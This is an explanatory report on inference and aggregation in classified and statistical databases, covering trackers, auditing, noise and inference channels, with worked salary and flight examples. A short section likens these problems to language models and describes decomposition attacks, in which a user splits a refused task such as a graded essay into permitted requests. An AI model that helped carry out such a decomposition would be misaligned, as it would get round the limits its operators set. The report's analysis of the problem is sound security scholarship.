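# The inference and aggregation problem in classified databases, and what it implies for harmful requests split into harmless parts

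## What the inference and aggregation problems are

The inference problem and the aggregation problem are related problems in computer security. Both arise in databases that hold secret and less secret information, when a user requests only items that the rules allow but combines them into something that the rules forbid. From the 1970s to the 1990s, database researchers, many of them with census or military data in mind, looked for ways to prevent this. Companies that offer language models, the programs behind chatbots, now face a similar problem, because a user can sometimes split a request that a model would refuse into smaller ones that it will answer.

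### Levels, clearances and labels

Governments classify secret information by how much harm its release would do. The uniform US system set out in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) has three levels. Officials mark information Confidential if they can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Everything else is unclassified. A clearance is an official finding that a person is fit to see information up to a given level. To get access under the order, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the information. Research on inference and aggregation mostly left need-to-know aside and focused on people who lack the required clearance. The researchers seldom cared which two levels were involved, so they called the less restricted one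 LOW and the more restricted one HIGH.

A multilevel database keeps LOW and HIGH data in one system and serves users with different clearances, so it needs a record of how sensitive each piece of data is. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), the standard the department used to rate computer systems, calls for a label on every stored object that reliably identifies the object's level.

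With labels in place, the access check is simple. When a user asks a question, the system finds the records that would answer it, compares each record's label with the user's clearance, and returns only the records at or below that level. A LOW user who asks for all cargo flights gets only the LOW flights. The check uses only the label and the clearance, so it does not take into account what the records mean or what the user has read before.

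### Deducing a secret and collecting one

In the inference problem, users deduce HIGH information from LOW information that they are allowed to see. One example comes from a 1991 workshop whose papers Burns collected in *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (1993). Victoria Ashby of the MITRE Corporation, which does research for the US government, had reviewed many of the guides that tell officials what to classify. She found that individual cargo movements were unclassified, but the plan that determined them was classified. Anyone who sees enough movements can start to reconstruct the plan.

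In the chapter *Inference Control* of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson gives an example that doesn't involve a database. A New Zealand journalist identified many officers in the country's signals intelligence service by searching lists of military and diplomatic personnel for patterns in their postings over time. The journalist presumably also had some idea of what an intelligence officer's career looks like. Such knowledge, which a user already has and the system neither stores nor can detect, is called outside knowledge. Because of it, two users with the same clearance who receive the same answers may be able to deduce quite different things.

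The aggregation problem arises when a collection of items has a higher classification level than any single item in it. In their 1996 research survey for the US National Computer Security Center, *Inference and Aggregation Issues in Secure Database Management Systems*, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues divided the problem into two kinds.

The first is data association, in which the link between two different items is sensitive. In the usual example, a LOW user may read the list of employees and the list of salaries, but which salary belongs to which employee is HIGH. Sushil Jajodia, a computer scientist at George Mason University, pointed out in his paper in the Burns volume that the exact match is sensitive, not the two lists taken together. Somebody could have both lists in full, each in its own random order, and still not know what a given colleague earns. Similarly, the names of companies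 and government agencies may be unclassified while the fact that a certain company works for a certain agency is classified. Data association turned out to be the tractable kind, since a designer can move the link into a separate table with a higher label.

In cardinal aggregation, many items of the same kind are sensitive together. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone directory, in which every entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Ashby and colleagues list several things the agency might be protecting, including the total number of staff, the size of each department (and so what the department can do), and the identity of employees with special skills. They insist that an agency should settle which it is protecting before it writes a rule. The choice affects how much of the book a reader needs to learn the secret. Half the book would give a fair estimate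 of the total number of staff, while one page could be enough to reveal a small group of specialists.

Their report has another example in which the danger is easier to identify. A communications network loses individual circuits from time to time. Information about any one outage is not sensitive, because an adversary who knows of only one or two cannot mount an effective attack. But an adversary who knows of all the outages may notice that the network depends on a single remaining point until the repairs are done, and can attack it there. Even so, the operators cannot practically keep every outage report secret.

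Guidance differs on when a collection of individually harmless records becomes sensitive. Some of the army guides that Ashby read made a set of more than five records secret and left smaller sets unclassified. A computer can enforce this rule, but the sixth record is no different in kind from the first five. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) write more generally in *Aggregation in Relational Databases* that releasing a limited part of a body of information often poses no security risk, while releasing a large enough part might. The 2009 executive order sets no number. It lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the compilation reveals an additional association or relationship that merits classification and that the separate items do not reveal. Someone must therefore judge what each compilation reveals.

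Authors use the two main terms slightly differently. Jajodia kept the word "aggregation" for cases like the telephone directory, and counted both these and data association as forms of the inference problem. Anderson reports that people in national security use "aggregation attack" for combining low-level sources to draw a high-level conclusion, which is inference by the definition above. Ashby and colleagues offer the most useful distinction. They treat inference as a weakness, something users can do, and aggregation as a type of rule that an authority sets, often in the hope of making an inference harder. On this view, the agency classifies its directory because of what a reader could work out from it. Some participants at the 1991 workshop took a similar view of the five-record rule. They said that the information to protect was what someone could infer from the records, and that the set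 of records was only a proxy for it.

### Why a working access check does not help

Inference is easy to confuse with direct disclosure, in which the system shows a HIGH record to a LOW user who runs a query, because the software has a fault or somebody mislabeled the record. In inference, the system shows the user nothing HIGH, so the user has to work the secret out and is usually left less than certain of it.

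The two kinds of aggregation mostly fall on opposite sides of this distinction. A LOW user who reads a table pairing names with salaries learns the secret without deducing anything, so a rule about data association guards against direct disclosure. A rule about the telephone directory or the outages usually guards against an inference.

The other related problem is the covert channel, which passes information through a feature of a computer that wasn't meant for communication. Suppose a program with access to HIGH data keeps the machine busy for a second to signal a one and leaves it idle for a second to signal a zero. A program at LOW cannot read HIGH data, but it can time the machine's responses and record the message. This requires an accomplice at HIGH and a code that both sides know, whereas an inference, as Jajodia noted, requires an active party only at LOW.

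Inferences differ from covert channels in two further ways. The values that support an inference got into the database through the ordinary work of honest staff, whereas a covert channel exploits a flaw in the system or relies on hidden malicious code. A covert channel can carry only HIGH data that the system holds, but an inference can succeed whether or not the secret was ever in the database. The New Zealand journalist's method would have worked just as well if no computer had stored a list of intelligence officers.

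A higher security rating therefore doesn't guarantee better protection against inference and aggregation. The Department of Defense's criteria ranked systems in four divisions, from D at the bottom through C and B to A, with numbered classes inside them. Access control by labels begins at class B1. The classes above B1 add progressively more assurance, particularly against covert channels, and the highest, A1, requires a verified design. Ashby and colleagues found that an A1 system would resist inference and aggregation no better than a B1 system. Jajodia had already written in 1991 that a database system could meet every requirement for A1 and still let information flow in ways that violate the security policy.

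The extra assurance does not prevent inference or aggregation because it only gives the buyer more confidence that the system compares clearances with labels correctly, even under attack. In these cases the system already makes every comparison correctly. A B1 system and an A1 system holding the same labelled data return the same answers to the same questions from a LOW user. An employee who looks up four hundred directory entries one after another receives four hundred authorised answers, and an inspector who later reads the log will find none that the system should have withheld under its own rules.

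The 1985 criteria had no requirement that directly addressed either problem. Ashby and colleagues did not consider this an oversight, because they thought the danger comes from the values in a particular database and what those values mean to a particular organisation. An evaluator testing a general-purpose product therefore has little to examine. They left the matter to the people who build and approve each system.

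Those people could raise the labels. If every outage report were HIGH, no LOW user could collect them. But the repair crews would then have to either go without the reports or get HIGH clearances, which would also give them access to HIGH material unrelated to circuits. An organisation has to protect its secrets, give its staff what they need and deal with outsiders who hold no clearance, and these aims conflict. The rule that leaves single items LOW and makes the collection HIGH is a compromise between them, but the access check cannot enforce it because it looks at one label at a time.

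### The same difficulty in a language model

Companies that run language models, which produce text in reply to written requests, set rules about which requests to refuse. A tutoring service that runs on such a model might refuse to write a student's graded essay but agree to suggest an outline, recommend sources, explain how to open an argument, and improve a paragraph that the student pastes in, because honest students ask for these things every day and learn from the answers. A student who wants the essay without the work can ask for each of them separately, over an evening or from two accounts, and combine the results. No single answer breaks the service's rules, and the questions may be word for word the ones an honest student would ask. Researchers call the deliberate use of this method, against a model that would refuse the whole task, a decomposition attack. The service is in much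 the same position as the agency with its directory, because it wants to keep giving out the parts while withholding the whole, but it decides about one part at a time.

Database researchers spent about twenty years studying whether a system that gives permitted answers can control what users can learn by combining those answers. This report examines what they concluded and how much of it applies to language models.

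## Statistical databases and the tracker, 1970s to 1989

Researchers first studied inference systematically in statistical databases, which hold a record for each person but give users only counts, sums and averages for groups. *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989), a survey of the protections proposed up to then, uses the example of a hospital where doctors may read a patient's whole record, but medical researchers may learn only how many patients of a given age or sex have a given diagnosis. In effect the single record is HIGH and the group figure is LOW, which is the opposite of the telephone directory. The danger is still inference, because a user may be able to deduce information about one person from several group figures.

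A single table can reveal information about individuals if its groups are small. Adam and Wortmann repeat a report that in 1963 the US Census Bureau gave the American Medical Association statistics on 188 doctors in Illinois. The statistics divided the doctors into more than two dozen categories, and each category by medical specialty and area, so readers could identify individual doctors.

### Refusing questions about small groups

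The obvious remedy is to refuse any question about too small a group. Researchers called this query-set-size control, where the query set is the group of records a question covers. The control needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows why with an invented college of twelve employees. The twelve salaries total $194,000, and the salaries of everyone except the female professors of computer science total $179,000. There is only one such professor, so her salary is the difference, $15,000. A system with N records therefore answers only if the query set contains at least k and at most N − k records, where the administrator chooses k.

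Denning and colleagues showed that a user can nearly always get round this rule. They built on the work of Jan Schlorer of the University of Ulm. He had found that someone who already knows a few facts about a person can learn another by splitting the known facts between several permitted questions and combining the answers. He called this a tracker, and a new one had to be built for each target. Denning and colleagues introduced a general tracker that works for everyone in the database.

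Let C describe a group too small to ask about, with fewer than k members, and let T describe some much larger group. The user asks how many people are in C or T, and then how many are in C or outside T. Everyone in the database is either in T or outside it, so the two answers together count each person once. They also count each member of C a second time, because a member of C who is in T turns up again in the second answer, and one who is outside T turns up again in the first. The two answers therefore add up to N plus the size of C, which gives

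count(C) = count(C or T) + count(C or not T) − N.

The system will answer both questions if T has between 2k and N − 2k members. The group "C or T" is then large enough because it contains all of T, and small enough because adding fewer than k people to at most N − 2k gives fewer than N − k. The same reasoning covers the other question, since the number of people outside T is also between 2k and N − 2k. The user finds N by adding the count for T to the count for everyone outside T. If C is too large to ask about, the user applies the method to the people outside C and subtracts the result from N.

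The tracker works on salary totals as well as on counts of people. Suppose a company has 100 employees and a database that answers queries only about groups of 10 to 90 people. The company has one lawyer, and a colleague wants to know what she earns. Any group of 20 to 80 people can serve as the tracker T, and the colleague picks the company's 40 women.

| Permitted question | People | Total salaries |
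|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | £1,600,000 |
| Men | 60 | £2,500,000 |
| Lawyers or women | 40 | £1,600,000 |
| Lawyers or men | 61 | £2,572,000 |

The first two rows give the totals for the company, 100 people and £4,100,000. The last two add up to 101 people and £4,172,000. So the company has exactly one lawyer, and she earns £72,000. The colleague had to know from outside the database who the lawyer is, but did not need to know the lawyer's sex. If she had been a man, the extra person would have appeared in the third row instead of the fourth, and the sums would have been the same. Now that the colleague has the company totals, finding the salary of the only driver or the only employee over 65 takes just two more questions about salaries for each.

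Raising k does not help much. In a company of 100, a general tracker can exist until k passes 25. Denning and colleagues also described a variant that uses two overlapping groups and can work up to k = 33, when the system refuses every question about fewer than 33 people or more than 67. They wrote that even with k close to half the database, a tracker aimed at one individual usually exists. Limits that strict would ruin the database as a source of statistics without protecting the records.

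Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues proved that one must exist in any database with at least 4k records and at least 2k + 1 distinguishable kinds of people. For k = 10, 21 different ages would supply enough kinds. Schlorer calculated that if the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99 per cent of the possible groups will work as trackers, so a user who guesses will probably find one quickly. The variety that makes a database interesting to statisticians also makes a tracker more likely. *The Tracker* concluded that no system can offer both complete secrecy for individuals and exact statistics for any group a user defines.

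### Limiting the overlap between questions

The questions in the example share most of their records. "Women" and "lawyers or women" match the same forty people. A system might therefore refuse any question that shares too many records with an earlier one.

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out how much safety this buys. In their model every question asks for the sum of exactly k values, which the user may choose freely. No two questions may share more than r records, and the user already knows l of the values. To learn one more value, the user must ask at least

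1 + (k − (l + 1)) / r

questions. The reason is that the first question brings in k values. One may be the target and l may be known already, but each of the others has to appear in a second question, or nothing will cancel it out. A later question can include at most r of them. If each question covers ten people, no two questions share more than one, and the user knows nothing beforehand, the formula gives 1 + 9/1 = 10 questions. For a user who already knows four of the salaries it gives six. If the system tolerates an overlap of three records, a user with no prior knowledge may need only four.

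Dobkin and colleagues also described an attack that comes fairly close to the minimum given by the formula. Suppose the attacker wants the lawyer's salary and arranges 90 other employees in a grid with nine rows of ten. The attacker asks for the total salary of each row, then for the total of each column of nine plus the lawyer. A row and a column share one person, and two columns share only the lawyer, so the system allows all 19 questions. The columns together contain everyone in the rows, plus the lawyer ten times. If the rows total £3,700,000 and the columns £4,420,000, the difference of £720,000 is ten times her salary, so she earns £72,000.

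An administrator who limited each user to nine questions would block this attack and, in the model, any other by a single user. But researchers can do hardly any work with nine totals of ten people each. Adam and Wortmann considered the minimum number of questions needed for an attack too low to hinder a snooper in practice. However, the attack assumes that a user can ask about any group of ten people, which is harder when the system accepts only descriptions such as "men over forty".

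Limits on overlap between queries hinder honest users far more than they hinder snoopers. A hospital could not publish a figure for all its patients and another for those receiving a particular treatment, because the second group lies inside the first. Denning and Schlorer point out in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983) that a single statistic about the whole database would rule out most others, and they dismiss the method as of no practical interest.

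It also fails against collusion. In the example, one employee could ask for the total salaries of the men, and another for the total salaries of the men and the lawyer. Neither has asked overlapping questions, but together they can subtract one answer from the other to get the lawyer's salary. Ross Anderson adds in *Inference Control* that the two employees may be one person registered under two names, and that an outsider may later take over an honest user's account.

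### Keeping track of what each user has learned

Overlap between questions is only a rough sign of danger, since many overlapping questions reveal nothing about anyone. An auditing system instead logs each user's questions and, before answering a new one, calculates whether the answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal information about an individual.

In 1982, Francis Chin and Gultekin Ozsoyoglu showed how to determine exactly when answering a query for a sum would reveal one person's confidential value. Their program, the audit expert, treats each answer as an equation whose unknowns are the confidential values. Suppose a user has learned the combined salary of Ann and Bob, that of Carol and Dan, and that of Ann, Carol and Eve. These totals don't reveal anyone's salary. But if the user also learned the total for Bob, Dan and Eve, they could add it to the total for Ann, Carol and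 Eve and subtract the other two totals, leaving twice Eve's salary. The audit expert stores the equations in a table, detects that the new one would reveal Eve's salary, and refuses the query.

Auditing is attractive because every answer it releases is exact. But the computation needed to check each new question grows with the square of the number of records, so the method suited only small databases. Choosing refusals to maximize what is released is computationally intractable. What users can learn also depends on the order of their questions. The audit expert prevents only exact disclosure. Unless the administrator has entered what two people already know, it will release their combined salary, from which either can work out what the other earns.

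Chin and Ozsoyoglu had a more ambitious plan for that difficulty. Their design for a complete system included a component that would keep an up-to-date record of what each group of users knew, both from earlier answers and from outside sources. Adam and Wortmann knew of no working system that implemented the whole design. In 1983, Mary McLeish made a less demanding proposal to examine the statistical pattern of a user's questions and estimate whether the user was trying to compromise the database. Her study remained preliminary.

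Separate logs have the same weakness as limits on overlap. If Eve's colleague asks the first three questions and a friend asks the fourth, neither log contains all the questions needed for the inference. For this reason, Adam and Wortmann doubted that auditing could work in practice, though they thought it was too early to abandon the idea. An administrator could treat all users as one person and keep a single log, but then each user's questions would leave fewer answers available to the others.

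### Withholding table cells

Statistical agencies that publish tables had long used a different method. They decide once what everyone may see, and leave out any cell that would reveal an individual's data. In Anderson's example, a university publishes average marks for each combination of major and minor subject, and only two students have combined geology with chemistry. Either could work out the other's mark from the average, so the university withholds that average.

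Withholding that one average is not enough if the university also publishes an average for chemistry as a whole, because a reader can reconstruct the missing figure from the rest of the row. The university must also withhold three harmless averages: one in the same row, one in the same column, and the one that completes the rectangle. In a table with m dimensions, hiding one cell generally means hiding 2<sup>m</sup> − 1 others, which is seven if the table also divides the students by sex.

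A related method merges small groups with their neighbours, so that users can ask only about the merged group as a whole. This method too can lose a lot of information. Adam and Wortmann report that the loss can exceed half the information when the records are thinly spread over many groups.

Readers of one fixed table gain nothing by colluding, because they all have the same figures. The protection depends on the table staying fixed. Working out which cells to withhold takes a lot of computation, and in a database that changes daily the selection is soon out of date.

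### Rounding, sampling and added noise

With the remaining methods of the period, a database answers more questions but less exactly. The simplest method is to round every figure, for example to the nearest multiple of five. Users accept this easily because they know how large the error can be, but the rounded figures no longer add up to the published totals. In an example from Denning and Schlorer, the entries in one column sum to 35 while the published total is 40. A snooper can sometimes undo the rounding by comparing several answers or using a tracker. Adam and Wortmann did not consider rounding effective by itself.

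A tracker depends on the user controlling exactly which records go into each answer, and sampling counters it more directly by removing that control. Dorothy Denning's *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980) proposed computing each answer from a random selection of the records that match the question. The wording of the question determines the selection, so a user who repeats the question gets the same answer.

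If the system keeps each matching record with probability p and n records match, the typical relative error in a count is the square root of (1 − p)/(np). With p at 15/16, the error is about 2.6 per cent for 100 matching records and falls below 1 per cent at about 670, so an honest user loses little accuracy. But a tracker subtracts large totals from one another to find one small value, and errors that are small relative to the totals are large relative to that value. When Denning tried random trackers on simulated databases of 100 to 1,000 records, the estimates of an individual's value were wrong by roughly four to six times the value itself.

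A snooper can still ask for the same group in different words, get a different sample each time, and average the answers. Denning calculated that finding the count for a group of 100 to within one record would take about 100 questions when p is 15/16 and about 1,500 when p is one half. Attacks on salaries take far more questions. In a database of 20,000 people, with a tracker covering about half of them, finding a typical salary to within a tenth would take more than 85,000 estimates. She judged this enough to stop anyone working by hand, but not necessarily a computer that generated the questions. Several colluding users could also divide the work. For small groups the samples often include everyone, so the system still needs a minimum group size.

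A system can add noise to its answers or to its data. If it adds a fresh random error to every answer, a user can remove the error by repeating the query and averaging the answers, and colluding users can do so faster. In 1984, Traub and colleagues proposed instead to give each person's value one permanent error and use the altered value for every query. If the system has added £9,000 to the lawyer's £72,000, the tracker will return £81,000 no matter how often it is used or by how many people. The individual errors largely cancel in an average over a large group.

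This method has less obvious drawbacks. An error of £3,000 helps hide a salary of £15,000 but does little to hide one of £150,000, so the errors have to grow with the salaries. A more serious problem is that noise distorts the relationships between variables, which are often what researchers want to study. Norman Matloff showed in 1986 that when the noise added to a variable is as spread out as the variable itself, the variable's apparent effect on another can shrink by half.

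Stanley Warner devised a method for surveys in 1965 that avoids this bias for a single yes-or-no fact, such as drug addiction. The system reverses each person's entry with a fixed probability, say 20 per cent, and corrects the total afterwards. If 25 people in 100 are addicted, about 20 of them will still have a "yes" on record, and so will about 15 of the other 75. The system can work back from these 35 recorded cases to an estimate of 25, although no single entry can be trusted. Extending the method to several related facts was an unsolved problem in 1989. Researchers had no general way to calculate how much protection a given amount of noise provides until they developed differential privacy in 2006.

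### Releasing a file instead of answering questions

Census agencies mostly avoided the problem of live queries. *Disclosure Avoidance Techniques Used for the 1960 Through 2010 Census* (2020) explains that US law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that identifies the person who supplied the information. The bureau still wanted researchers to run their own analyses, so it prepared a separate file of individual records for them and did not release the originals.

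For the 1960 census, the Census Bureau released a tape containing one of every thousand records. The bureau had removed names and exact addresses, suppressed extreme values such as very high incomes, and added some noise. Researchers could run any combination of queries on the tape without anyone having to check them. A snooper who found a record resembling a neighbour's could not be sure it was the neighbour's, since the neighbour had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being on the tape.

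With such a file, the database owner has no history of questions to track, and colluding users can pool only their outside knowledge. But a sample of one record in a thousand is useful only if the population is very large. Denning noted that for a company of 100 employees or a hospital with a few thousand patients, a small fixed sample would be statistically worthless and soon out of date. Preparing the file in advance also doesn't remove the underlying limit. Anderson observes that checking questions one at a time and sanitising the data beforehand are mathematically the same, because in both cases only certain combinations of answers are safe to release.

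The bureau also published tables, which it protected separately. For the 1970 and 1980 censuses, it withheld some tables for areas with few people or households, according to the Population Reference Bureau's guide *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census*. From 1990, it swapped the locations of similar households in nearby areas. The rules for tables were weaker than those for files, and *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2025) exploited that difference to reconstruct individual records from published tables.

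### The 1989 comparison

Adam and Wortmann compared all these methods on how well each protected individuals, how much useful information it withheld or distorted, whether it still worked when a snooper had outside knowledge, and what resources it took to run. No method did well on all four criteria, and none prevented both exact disclosure and partial disclosure, in which a snooper learns a value approximately or rules one out.

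For databases that change constantly and answer questions live, the survey favoured adding error over refusing questions. Its most promising candidates were Denning's random samples, the permanent noise of Traub and colleagues, Warner's reversals, and a scheme by Leland Beck that varies the noise so that averaging it out is slow. All four prevent exact disclosure, though some need extra protection for very small groups, and all let the administrator choose how much accuracy to give up for safety. The survey also recommended combining methods, as Denning and Schlorer had in 1983, when they argued that a few simple restrictions with some noise would be acceptable for many purposes.

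Adam and Wortmann also wanted researchers to stop trying to prevent all disclosure. They agreed with the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius, who had argued in 1977 that the only way to eliminate disclosure might be to eliminate statistics. He called the realistic aim statistical disclosure control, which meant ensuring that a user would have to ask a large number of questions to get a good estimate of anyone's data. The administrator would decide how many, based on how sensitive the data were.

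This aim suits secrets that a snooper approaches gradually, by adding and subtracting numbers. Near the end of their survey, Adam and Wortmann listed logical inference among the threats that researchers had only begun to explore. Matthew Morgenstern had described it in 1987 for databases that do not hold statistics, where a user may need only one or two permitted facts and an understanding of what they mean to infer a secret.

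## Inferring classified facts from unclassified ones, 1982 to 1995

Military databases hold few averages. One might record that an aircraft leaves an airfield on Tuesday with a certain cargo, and a LOW user who knows what such cargo is for can work out the mission without any arithmetic. In the summer of 1982, the US Air Force held a study on how to build databases that could keep records like these at several security levels. The study's research agenda lasted almost a decade. At the 1991 workshop whose papers Burns collected, Joseph Giordano of the Air Force's Rome Laboratory said the agenda would be complete when SRI International, a research institute in California, delivered the prototype of a multilevel database called SeaView.

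SeaView could label individual values, so one record might have a LOW flight number and a HIGH destination. Such fine labels let an organisation release more of its data, but a LOW value can help someone infer a HIGH value in the same record. Designers needed a precise definition of when this had happened, and preferably a program that could detect it.

### Defining an inference problem

Dorothy Denning, who had helped devise the general tracker, gave the simplest definition in 1986. It divides the data for each user into a VISIBLE set that the user may read and an INVISIBLE set that the user may not. A third set, KNOWN, holds everything the user knows, whether from earlier answers or any other source. There is an inference problem if KNOWN and INVISIBLE overlap. Dobkin and colleagues had used much the same test for statistical databases in 1979.

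The definition is clear but hard to apply, because nobody can write out a real person's KNOWN set. Jajodia called this the biggest difficulty in the field. Denning and many others avoided this problem by making the closed-world assumption that if a user can derive Y from X, both are in the database. Ashby and colleagues show that this still covers many inferences, including those drawn from stored values and statistics, the names of tables and columns, the rules that the data must obey, a missing record, or a record that vanishes because someone has raised its label. The assumption excludes specialist knowledge, common knowledge and common sense, all of which a real adversary will use.

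In 1984, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had defined the problem in terms of steps of reasoning instead of what a person knows. They wrote x → y to mean that someone who has fact x can infer fact y. They required only that every fact lead to itself and that if x leads to y and y leads to z, then x leads to z. A set of facts is inferentially closed if nobody can use the facts in it to infer one outside it. There is an inference problem if the set of all answers that the system could give to a LOW user is not closed.

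Goguen and Meseguer left open which rules of inference to use, and that choice determines whether a computer can run the test. They noted that for most rules of interest, the question of whether some facts lead to a given conclusion is at best semidecidable. A program can generate chains of reasoning one after another, and if one reaches the secret, the program will eventually find it. If none does, the program may run forever without settling the question. The search can therefore prove that a database is unsafe, but a security officer needs to know that it is safe, which the search cannot in general establish.

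The difficulty arises with general rules such as "all birds can fly". Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel of SRI observed in the Burns volume that a simpler logic without such rules can describe most databases. In that logic, a program can always determine whether LOW facts prove a HIGH one, though doing so may take a lot of computation.

### Measuring how much a fact reveals

Both definitions treat inference as all or nothing. Denning and her SRI colleague Matthew Morgenstern proposed a measure of how much one fact reveals about another. It uses the standard measure of uncertainty from information theory, written H. For n equally likely possibilities, H is the base-2 logarithm of n, in bits, or about the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the right one. Let H(y) be the uncertainty about a secret y, and H<sub>x</sub>(y) the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows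 x. Then

INFER(x → y) = (H(y) − H<sub>x</sub>(y)) / H(y).

The result is 0 if x reveals nothing about y, and 1 if x settles it.

Jajodia's paper in the Burns volume has an example that suits the measure, although he gives no numbers. A plane's destination is secret, but the amount of fuel each destination requires is not, so anyone who knows how much fuel a plane needs has a clue to where it is going. Suppose there are 16 equally likely destinations and four possible fuel amounts, each required by four of the destinations. Suppose also that only one of the four destinations matching the plane's fuel has an airfield that can handle this type of aircraft.

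| What the LOW user knows | Possible destinations | Uncertainty left | INFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 16 | 4 bits | 0 |
| The fuel figure | 4 | 2 bits | 0.5 |
| The fuel figure and the suitable airfields | 1 | 0 bits | 1.0 |

The fuel figure has ruled out twelve of the sixteen destinations, so the score of 0.5 is not the fraction ruled out. The score also doesn't show how many destinations remain. If the fuel figure had left 256 of 65,536 possible destinations, INFER would still be 0.5, but the destination would be much harder to guess.

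The measure made it possible to treat inference as a matter of degree, and Jajodia argued that an organisation should sometimes tolerate a small inference threat. In his example, the threat is not serious because so many destinations need the same fuel, and removing it would mean clearing everyone who refuels aircraft to the Secret level. He suggested that a trusted user make a table of planes and their fuel needs, release it at a lower level, and replace it from time to time. LOW users could not safely compile the table themselves, because the system would have to consult the secret destinations to answer their queries.

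Denning and Morgenstern had two serious objections to their own measure. The first was that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to find the value of H<sub>x</sub>(y). In the example, someone would have to know how likely each destination was and what a particular user could conclude from the fuel. The second was that the measure ignores how much work the inference takes. An encrypted message usually determines the original text, since a reader could in principle try every key until one produced sense. No uncertainty remains, so INFER is 1, the same score as for a secret that anyone could look up in a table. But trying every key is hardly practical. (Ashby and colleagues print the remaining uncertainty in this example as 1, which must be a slip for 0.)

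Morgenstern built a larger theory on the measure in 1987 and 1988. He defined the "sphere of influence" of a core of LOW data as everything a user could infer from it, and counted a statement as inferable if the core reduced uncertainty about the statement by more than a chosen threshold. He also worked backward from a HIGH fact to all the LOW data that contribute to it. A route from LOW data to a HIGH fact is called an inference channel. Garvey and colleagues found the theory appealing but wrote that it had proved impractical to implement.

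Leon Buczkowski of Ford Aerospace thought that ordinary probabilities would be more practical. His Database Inference Controller was meant to store a network of how secret values depended on combinations of LOW ones. It would calculate the chance that a user could infer each secret and recommend new labels to a security officer. It required many probabilities that nobody could estimate precisely. The project ended with a top-level design.

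### Allowing for outside knowledge

Garvey, Lunt and Stickel sorted inference channels by how much a user has to add to the LOW data. In a deductive channel, the LOW data are enough to prove the HIGH fact. In an abductive channel, the proof works only if the user also knows something the database does not contain. In a probabilistic channel, the LOW data and the user's knowledge make the HIGH fact more likely than the organisation is prepared to accept. Garvey and colleagues considered abductive channels a much more serious problem than deductive ones, because most inferences depend on something the user already knows.

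Their example starts with the usual remedy for data association, which puts names and salaries in separate LOW tables and the link between them in a HIGH one. A designer then adds each employee's start date, which is not secret, to the salary table. A LOW user who remembers when a colleague started can look for salaries with that date, and if there is only one, it is the colleague's. The design still looks safe under the closed-world assumption, because no LOW record connects the date with a name. Storing the date with the names instead solves the problem.

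Abductive reasoning can find this flaw because it works backwards. Doctors use it when they look for a disease that would explain a symptom. Here a program starts from the secret, a colleague's salary, and searches for assumptions that would let a LOW user prove it. It would report that the proof requires the user to know the starting date and only a few people to have started on that date. A security manager then decides whether those assumptions are plausible, as they plainly are in this example.

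Some assumptions will always complete a proof, so the program needs a way to discard silly ones. SRI's program gave a weight to each assumption and each step of reasoning, and favoured the proof with the lowest total. If assumptions had low weights, it favoured short proofs that took a lot for granted. If their weights were infinite, it accepted only what the database could prove, and found only deductive channels. Long proofs had higher totals because they demanded more work from a snooper. If the lowest total is high enough, the organisation can argue that the secret is reasonably safe. But somebody still has to set the weights, which means guessing what LOW users are likely to know.

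The same problem arises with probabilistic channels. Garvey and colleagues proposed calculating likelihoods with Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining uncertain evidence. An analyst who knows an aircraft's range may be confident that it will land at one of six airports but have no idea which. Under conventional probability theory, the analyst must divide that confidence among the six, which adds information nobody has. Under Dempster-Shafer theory, the analyst can assign it to the six as a group and divide it only when other evidence allows. The method needs fewer invented numbers, but it still relies on an estimate of what users know.

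Donald Marks asked in 1994 what a database could guarantee without any such estimate. Suppose that a flight's cargo is LOW and its mission is HIGH, and a user tries to infer that every flight carrying cameras is on reconnaissance. The user might rely on any number of facts outside the database, such as who makes the cameras and which squadron trains with them. The system cannot follow that reasoning, but it stores both the cargo and the mission of each flight. If the reasoning is sound, every stored flight that carries cameras must have a reconnaissance mission. A single stored flight with cameras and a different mission therefore proves that no sound reasoning leads from cameras to reconnaissance, whatever the user knows.

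If there is no such exception, the data cannot show whether the pattern is a coincidence or something a user could have worked out, so a cautious administrator has to treat it as an inference channel. Coincidences will be common in a small database. Marks also noted that the system can control an inference only if it stores both the starting facts and the conclusion, so his argument offers no protection in cases like the New Zealand journalist's.

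The guarantee also has two limits. It prevents a user from being certain of a flight's mission, but if nine in ten flights with cameras are on reconnaissance, a user who guesses will usually be right. It also covers only inferences from cargo to missions in general. It doesn't cover a user who has seen the crew of a particular flight, because that user is reasoning about a single record, which cannot contain an exception to its own pattern.

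### The cost of choosing better labels

When designers found a channel, they usually tried to close it by raising the label on one of the LOW facts. Catherine Meadows stated the ideal as a "Basic Security Principle" that the label on a piece of data should be at least as high as the labels on all the data that affect it. Ashby and colleagues objected that nobody can anticipate every inference, since there may be a very large number of them, and that some of the facts that support an inference are already public or the law requires the organisation to publish them. Raising a label also creates a new secret, which other LOW facts may reveal.

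Many of these inferences depend on a functional dependency, a rule by which one value determines another. If everyone of the same rank earns the same salary, a user who knows one captain's salary knows every captain's. In *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, Su and Ozsoyoglu (1991) give a military example in which a user who knows that every warship carries the same set of weapons can fill in weapons entries above his clearance. Hiding the rule does not help, because users know it from their work, so the labels on the data have to account for it.

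A designer can prevent such inferences by labeling everything HIGH, but it is hard to prevent them while leaving as much data as possible available to LOW users. In 1986, Su proved that this problem is NP-complete when users already know the dependencies. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them. The labeling problem is hard because the choices interact. If rank and length of service together determine a salary, a designer can protect the salary by raising the label on either one. The better choice depends on what else rank reveals and who needs to see it, and a large database has many such choices, each of which affects others.

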